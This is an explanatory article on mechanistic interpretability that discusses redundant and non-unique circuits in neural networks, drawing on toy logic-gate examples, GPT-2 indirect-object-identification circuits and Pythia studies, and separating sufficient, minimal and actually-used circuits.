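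Removing one node at a time from the full network doesn't help, because the output survives the loss of either. If we instead set both nodes to 0 and restored one at a time, each would restore the output, so both would look important. But if the output were A AND B, restoring either node alone would do nothing, and this method would miss both. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) uses such gates to determine which connections different discovery methods recover. It also distinguishes faithfulness from completeness, which requires the behaviour to disappear when we remove the circuit. {A} is faithful but incomplete, because B still produces the output when A is removed.

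Interventions on single nodes recover the whole mechanism. We fix one node at a chosen value, in the network and in each circuit, and compare the outputs. If the node lies outside a circuit, fixing it doesn't change that circuit's output.

| | No intervention | A set to 1 | A set to 0 | B set to 1 | B set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | X | 1 | X | 1 | X |
| {A} | X | 1 | 0 | X | X |
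| {B} | X | X | X | 1 | 0 |
| {A, B} | X | 1 | X | 1 | X |

Setting A to 1 rules out {B}, and setting A to 0 rules out {A}. Only {A, B} matches the network in every column.

The test's result depends on which values we set the nodes to. Suppose the output were A OR B OR C, where C is always 0 on this task. Setting C to 1 would change the output, so the test would force C into the circuit even though it never contributes. An interchange intervention avoids this by using only values that the node takes for some other task input. Then {A, B} and {A, B, C} both pass, and we can sensibly prefer the smaller one, but only because the interventions have already ruled out {A} and {B}.

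We knew in advance which interventions would separate these circuits. In a large network, redundant paths may be active only in some contexts, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* says that finding the right interventions is an open problem.

### A backup that normally does nothing

A small change to the example makes the smallest circuit even more misleading. If B copies X only when A is 0, then B is always 0 in the intact network, because A blocks it whenever X is 1 and there is nothing to copy when X is 0. But {B} still works as a circuit, because ablating A unblocks B. {B} is therefore a minimum circuit even though B does nothing in normal operation. Recording B's activations in the intact network would reveal this, but the ablation test would not.

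Language models contain parts that behave somewhat like this. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work on GPT-2, a small language model, in which some attention heads stayed largely inactive until researchers ablated the heads that normally did the task.

### Counting every circuit in a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough for every circuit to be listed. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR. They ran each of its circuits on its own, and 85 made no errors.

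Some of these 85 circuits may be the same mechanism with harmless connections added, because the count includes circuits of every size. Five such connections, each either present or absent, would turn one circuit into 2⁵ = 32.

The next step produced far more alternatives. For each circuit, Méloux and colleagues looked for ways to read every neuron as a logic gate that fits its activations. They found an average of 535.8 readings per circuit, or 45,543 in all. To see how this can happen, take a neuron that adds two binary inputs, so its activation is 0, 1 or 2. If we read anything above 0 as "true", it is an OR gate, and if we read only 2 as "true", it is an AND gate. So even if we had a unique smallest circuit, we might not have a unique algorithm. (Some of this ambiguity comes from insisting that each neuron is a single gate. The neuron in this example simply computes a sum.)

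Widening the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000. These counts are lower bounds, because only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network were tested. No network had just one explanation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone had 3,209 valid circuits.

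Méloux and colleagues conclude that sparsity can't single out one explanation in their experiments. They also question whether we should dismiss an entirely different explanation just because it uses one more node.

### Nearly separate circuits in GPT-2

Chen and colleagues looked for the same problem in GPT-2, a pretrained language model. They learned masks over its edges, set the removed edges to zero and left the weights unchanged. After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges. They measured overlap as the number of edges the two circuits shared divided by the number in at least one of them.

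Their best-known task is indirect object identification (IOI). After a prompt such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model should prefer "Mary" to "John". The other tasks cover grammar and Python documentation.

| Task | Accuracy, first circuit (%) | Accuracy, second circuit (%) | Overlap (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 100 | 100 | 4.1 |
| Grammatical sentence pairs (BLiMP) | 96.8 | 92.6 | 5.1 |
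| Pronoun gender | 96.0 | 95.3 | 6.2 |
| Pronoun number | 98.0 | 91.3 | 5.3 |
| Determiner and noun | 100 | 96.2 | 5.8 |
| Python documentation | 98.9 | 100 | 11.0 |

They define a circuit as faithful with tolerance ε if its accuracy is at most ε below the full model's. The two IOI circuits satisfy this with ε = 0, since both circuits and the full model score 100%. On other tasks, the two circuits' accuracies are only roughly equal, differing by up to 6.7 percentage points.

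The IOI circuits have 1,158 and 1,289 edges and share 96. That is about twice the overlap expected by chance, since two random sets of these sizes drawn from the model's roughly 32,500 edges would share about 46, though Chen and colleagues describe the overlap as close to chance.

Both IOI circuits also seem to be complete, since removing either from the full model reduces accuracy to about 46%, slightly below guessing. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) had predicted that a faithful and complete circuit would be "relatively unique", but these two share only 96 edges. If they are separate mechanisms, it is odd that accuracy falls so far when the first is removed, because 1,193 of the second's 1,289 edges remain. In the example with A and B, removing one copy leaves the other working. Here, the second circuit may depend on some of the shared edges, or the model's other remaining edges may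 disrupt it.

### A small shared core

Further results suggest that the shared edges matter a great deal. Chen and colleagues found 20 circuits for IOI, averaging about 930 edges each. Only 11 edges appeared in all of them, or 0.15% of the edges used across the 20 circuits, but those 11 alone reach more than 90% accuracy. Three of them reach 86.7%, and they form a single path from the input through the first feedforward layer and a late attention head to the output. The overlap score counts every edge equally, so it makes the circuits look more different than they are.

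So most of these circuits are far from minimal if we allow a loss of 10 percentage points. They show that many circuits can be sufficient, but not that there are many minimum circuits.

Chen and colleagues argue that the three-edge core isn't essential either. Removing any one of its edges from the full model leaves accuracy at 99.8% or higher. But removing any two reduces it to about 31%, so removing the edges one at a time doesn't reveal their importance, much as with A and B. A search that excluded all three edges found no circuit above 80% accuracy.

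It did find good circuits without the core when Chen and colleagues split the prompts by the order of the names. But this split makes the task easier, because if the answer is always the first name, a circuit can succeed by copying that name without working out who gave the drink to whom.

The target also affects how much circuits overlap. With a different search method on IOI, the lowest overlap between two runs was 6.4% when circuits only had to choose the right name. It rose to 34% when they had to reproduce the model's whole distribution over next tokens. A stricter target therefore seems to rule out some alternative circuits, but far from all.

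Chen and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect many circuits. If each edge adds a roughly fixed amount to the output, a circuit's output is roughly the sum of those amounts. There are so many possible sets of edges that some very different sets should have nearly the same sum. Small differences between sums don't matter, because the model usually scores the right answer higher by some margin. But edges are unlikely to contribute fixed amounts when pruning removes 96% of the others. The argument is also weaker for the smallest circuits, because there are far fewer sets of three edges than of a thousand.

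### Can different circuits share a mechanism?

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* argues that circuits with different edges can perform the same computation. In its main task, a model sees five tokens and then a target token, followed by ten unrelated tokens and the first five again, and should predict the target. The study varied how common the tokens were in the training data and extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models.

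In the largest model, circuits for tokens of different frequencies shared an average of 36.6% of their edges. Repeated extractions for the same frequency shared about as many (38.5%), so the low overlap doesn't show that the circuits were specialised. The edges that seemed specific to one frequency weren't specialised either. When added to the edges shared by all the circuits, they helped on other frequencies 81–97% as much as on their own. In all but the smallest model, the edges that most conditions shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activations between frequencies also indicated that the circuits represented the information in the same way.

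These tests can detect real differences. The study trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from memory after another, and the tests distinguished the two rules. But the tests wouldn't detect specialisation at particular token positions or in features within a component.

This is good evidence that low overlap doesn't imply different mechanisms. It doesn't settle the question for the GPT-2 circuits, which come from other tasks and from a search that deliberately reduced their overlap. The 11-edge core suggests that those circuits share at least part of a mechanism. We would learn more by making the same interventions in both circuits of each pair and checking whether their outputs change in the same way.

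The answer also depends on what we want to explain. {A} and {B} both copy X to the output, so they are the same mechanism if we want to explain what the network computes, but different mechanisms if we want to predict what happens when someone edits A. Deleting the minimum circuit {A} would not remove the behaviour, because B would still copy X to the output.

One way to look for a spare copy is to remove the circuit and search again. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) did this in four models, for circuits that track whether something is alive, and the second search found almost nothing. The same test would have found B immediately, so a simple spare copy is unlikely in those models. But the test could miss an alternative that shares a few essential edges with the first circuit, as the GPT-2 circuits may, or, as the paper notes, a backup spread over many edges.

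### Sufficient, smallest and actually used

Reports of small circuits often run together three claims that need different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence needed | {A} | {A, B} |
|---|---|---|---|
| This subnetwork suffices. | It meets a stated target when we ablate everything else. | True | True |
| No smaller one suffices. | An exhaustive search or a matching lower bound. | True | False |
| This is how the network computes the task. | Interventions in the intact network have the effects that the circuit predicts, including on parts outside it. | False | True |

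The last two rows show that the smallest circuit and the mechanism can differ even when we know both exactly. A successful pruning run establishes only the first claim, and only for the inputs and ablation it used.

Stability doesn't establish the third claim either. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz et al., 2026) guarantees that a circuit's certified parts stay the same after small changes to the dataset. But a method that always broke ties alphabetically would also be stable, since it would return {A} every time.

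Retraining after pruning weakens the third claim in particular. In the earlier example y = a + b, the smallest retrained network that computes y within a small error keeps only c, the third unit, which was almost equal to a + b but which the original network did not use.

The same could happen on a larger scale in the retrained versions of LLaMA-2-7B. A retrained subnetwork may still suggest how the original model works, but we would have to test that idea by intervening in the model with its original weights.
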